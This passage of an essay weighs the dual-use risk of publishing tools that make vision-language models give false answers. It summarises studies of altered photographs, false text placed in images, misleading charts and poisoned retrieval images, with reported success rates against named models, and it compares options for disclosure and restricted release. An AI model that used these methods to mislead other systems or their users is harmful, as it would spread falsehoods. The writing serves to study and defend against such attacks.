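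This kind of attack therefore needs much more than a plausible false answer. The researchers didn't vary how the false answers were written, so the comparison can't show whether better ones would have raised the 38.5%. According to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), the alteration step is difficult because earlier methods fit the stand-in models too closely, so their effects transfer weakly to other models.

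An attacker may not need a generator. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues chose every target by hand and altered the pictures with a method from 2016, again using public models as stand-ins. In one experiment, they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that models would take them for fakes. They then asked each of six models five times whether each photograph was authentic.

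| Model | Called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% |

The paper says that all models except Claude failed in most cases, but Qwen failed in slightly less than half. The paper's table gives no failure rates for the unaltered photographs, though they are presumably low for such famous events.

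Choosing the target pictures took some thought, however. The model answers according to what it perceives, so the attacker has to find a picture for which an accurate answer amounts to the false claim. This often means probing the model to learn how it describes such pictures. A generator that took over this planning could save an attacker real effort.

Another experiment shows when a specific false answer matters. The researchers altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures.

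| Model | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

An attacker who wants the model to give any false answer would have succeeded in about 91% of cases on average, compared with about 40% for an attacker who wants one particular false answer. A generator of false answers helps only with the second goal.

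When an attacker presents the false answer as words, more of the work is writing, because there are no pixels to optimize. Chung and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that 7% of the model's answers stayed the same with false text in the image, compared with 35% and 37% for two ways of altering pixels. The text had an advantage because it contained false answers to several questions at once. Anyone can add words to an image file, but getting them in front of a camera on a real street is harder. Chung and colleagues list their method's dependence on a controlled, predictable environment as one of its main limitations.

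Invented figures can illustrate how much of the work a generator could save. Suppose a person takes half a minute to write a false answer, and the other jobs take the following times in minutes.

| Attack | Writing | Altering | Delivering | Share saved by a generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed claim | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Altered pixels | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 1.6% |
| Words on a real street | 0.5 | 0 | 120 | 0.4% |

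A published generator saves an attacker a large share of the work only when delivering the false answer takes almost no effort. Even then, a short prompt to any language model saves the same half minute, so the attacker gains little from the generator unless its answers are better.

The advantage over simpler methods depends on the generator. AutoConverter's distractors were clearly harder for models than those from a simple prompt, but the chart generator of Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues was only slightly more effective than misleading designs picked at random. Its main advantage was that it could target a specific wrong answer, which one model gave in 13.2% of cases.

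Releasing a generator that has learned from a target model's reactions would give an attacker more than a short prompt does. Ahn and colleagues trained one to deceive CLIP, and it succeeded about twice as often as the untrained version, even on models not used in its training.

### What testers need and attackers can do without

Testers and attackers can start from the same false answers, but they need different things from them.

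| | Tester | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | has to verify every answer | can tolerate some true ones |
| Correct answer | usually has it from the dataset | may not know it |
| Question | chooses it | may not know it |
| Repeated attempts | reports the average | may need only one success |

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 counts that are meant to be false, but 50 are true. A tester has to find and remove those 50, because a model that corrected its answer to match one would be scored as misled. An attacker can use all 1,000, wasting 50 attempts but still having 950 false counts. Only testers need the kind of checking that the six students did on AutoConverter's questions. An attacker who wants to spread one particular falsehood does have to know that it is false, but only has to check it once.

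Some attackers don't need an answer that is false for the image. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study systems that retrieve pictures as evidence. A general-purpose model supplies a wrong answer, and other models edit a picture until it supports that answer. The checking step tests whether the edited picture supports the wrong answer, whereas a tester would check whether the original picture rules it out. A model that reads the edited picture correctly will give the wrong answer, so better vision would not protect it unless it could also detect that the picture is not authentic.

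The generators in *Omni-Attack* and in the driving paper take the correct answer as input. A tester gets it from the dataset. An attacker with one photograph can count the cars by hand, but an attacker with thousands would have to rely on a model, which will sometimes miscount.

An attacker who doesn't know the question is at a greater disadvantage. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested models on pictures altered mainly to target the central object. In the harsher of two settings, the image encoder's accuracy at recognizing objects fell from 89.21% to 6.56%. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about the pictures fell much less, from 78.43% to 51.22%, partly because many of the questions weren't about the central object. If an attacker had disguised a bus in the street photograph, the model might still count the ten cars correctly.

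Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found the same limit with altered screenshots of news articles. Several models named the wrong person when asked only whom the article was about, but the attack failed when the question directed attention to the text. They also describe goals that an attacker cannot achieve by altering the picture unless they also write the question.

An attacker can make up for some of these handicaps by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

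1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defense stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on the same picture are probably not independent, so the true chance would be lower. Still, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues call their success rates lower bounds, because an attacker could test variants in private before using one in public. A tester who reported only the best of 20 attempts would overstate how often the model fails.

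### Evidence of actual misuse

Success in an experiment doesn't show that anyone uses these methods to do harm. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write that attacks with altered pictures have remained mostly a curiosity for more than a decade, partly because simpler methods often achieve the same ends. They argue that this may have changed now that people ask models to check news pictures and compare products. But their evidence comes from their own attacks, and they say only that attacks by others may start to appear. The researchers who studied driving, charts and planted pictures also measured only their own attacks.

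The chart study comes closest to real cases because Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues used only misleading designs with at least five known real-world examples. These examples show that misleading charts reach the public, but not that anyone generated them automatically, and some of the designers may have made honest mistakes.

A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that misuse is rare. If a model answers "15 cars" because someone added false text to the picture, the error looks like an ordinary miscount, and few people would investigate. For the same reason, nobody can say with much confidence how often published generators have contributed to harm. Researchers can measure what a generator adds to an attack but not who uses it, so the second premise of the dual-use argument is easier to test than its conclusion.

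### What researchers say and what they release

Most of these papers mention the risk of misuse, and most of them release a good deal anyway.

| | Position on misuse | Released or described |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | call for care in research and disclosure | the generator's prompt, with a promise of code |
| Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues | acknowledge that others could exploit the techniques | code and dataset |
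| Liang and colleagues | acknowledge possible dual use | code and dataset |
| Jain and colleagues | acknowledge a tension between sharing knowledge and misuse | analysis without step-by-step instructions |
| Zhang and colleagues | judge that disclosure does more good than harm | the method, after notifying one company |

Chung and colleagues warn that testing and deploying such attacks could endanger the public, yet their paper includes the whole prompt, with worked examples about driving. Withholding it would have done little to protect the public, because a prompt that asks for wrong answers is easy to write. The parts of the paper about putting words into real traffic scenes call for more care.

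In their survey, Jain and colleagues rely on peer-reviewed sources and avoid what they call "exploit-ready artifacts". They had little to withhold, because a survey has no attack of its own to release. Leaving such material out probably prevents little misuse, since anyone can look up the 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities summarized in their main table. But Jain and colleagues admit that a survey makes those studies easier to find and understand, and leaving out instructions at least avoids making the attacks easier to carry out.

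Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues say that they follow responsible disclosure by giving enough detail for analysis, detection and mitigation. In computer security, responsible disclosure usually means telling the developer about a flaw before publishing it and allowing time for a fix. They don't mention doing this in their ethics statement. They released their code under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what people may use it for.

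On February 3, 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok on the platform X, and offered to wait two months. They received no response. They had tested models from six companies, but their disclosure statement names only xAI, as the operator of the most prominent affected product. They justify publication by arguing that the weaknesses probably exist regardless of their work and that defensive research needs transparency.

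### Ways to release less

One option is to release a checked set of false answers but keep the generator private. All testers would use the same false answers, and people could verify each one. An attacker would get false answers only for the pictures in the set. But a hospital that wants to test a model on its own scans would have no false answers for them, and a developer who trained a model on the set might only teach it the set's patterns.

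Someone with a language model and the dataset that Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues released could rebuild much of the chart generator, because the worked examples that guide it come from that dataset. Keeping the code private would have achieved little unless they had also withheld the examples.

Telling developers first works best when one developer is responsible for a weakness and can repair it during the waiting period. But false answers in general mislead models from many companies, and no single patch removes the problem. Advance notice can still be useful if it leads to changes in the product instead of the model. For example, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues suggest that a platform could label its model's answers about pictures as possibly manipulated or limit how widely they spread.

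Researchers could also restrict access by giving a generator only to people they have vetted, or by running it as a service and keeping records of its use. Shevlane and Dafoe consider staged and restricted releases of this kind. Someone then has to decide whom to trust, and independent testers without the right connections may not get access. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if attackers can't easily rebuild the generator.

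By that standard, restricting a prompt that asks for false answers makes little sense, because attackers can write their own and testers benefit from seeing exactly how the answers were made. Restricting a generator trained on the reactions of particular models makes more sense, because attackers would need time and skill to reproduce it, while the developers of those models could get access directly. The case for restriction is strongest for detailed instructions on placing false answers in real settings such as streets, since most defenders can measure the same weakness with edited images.
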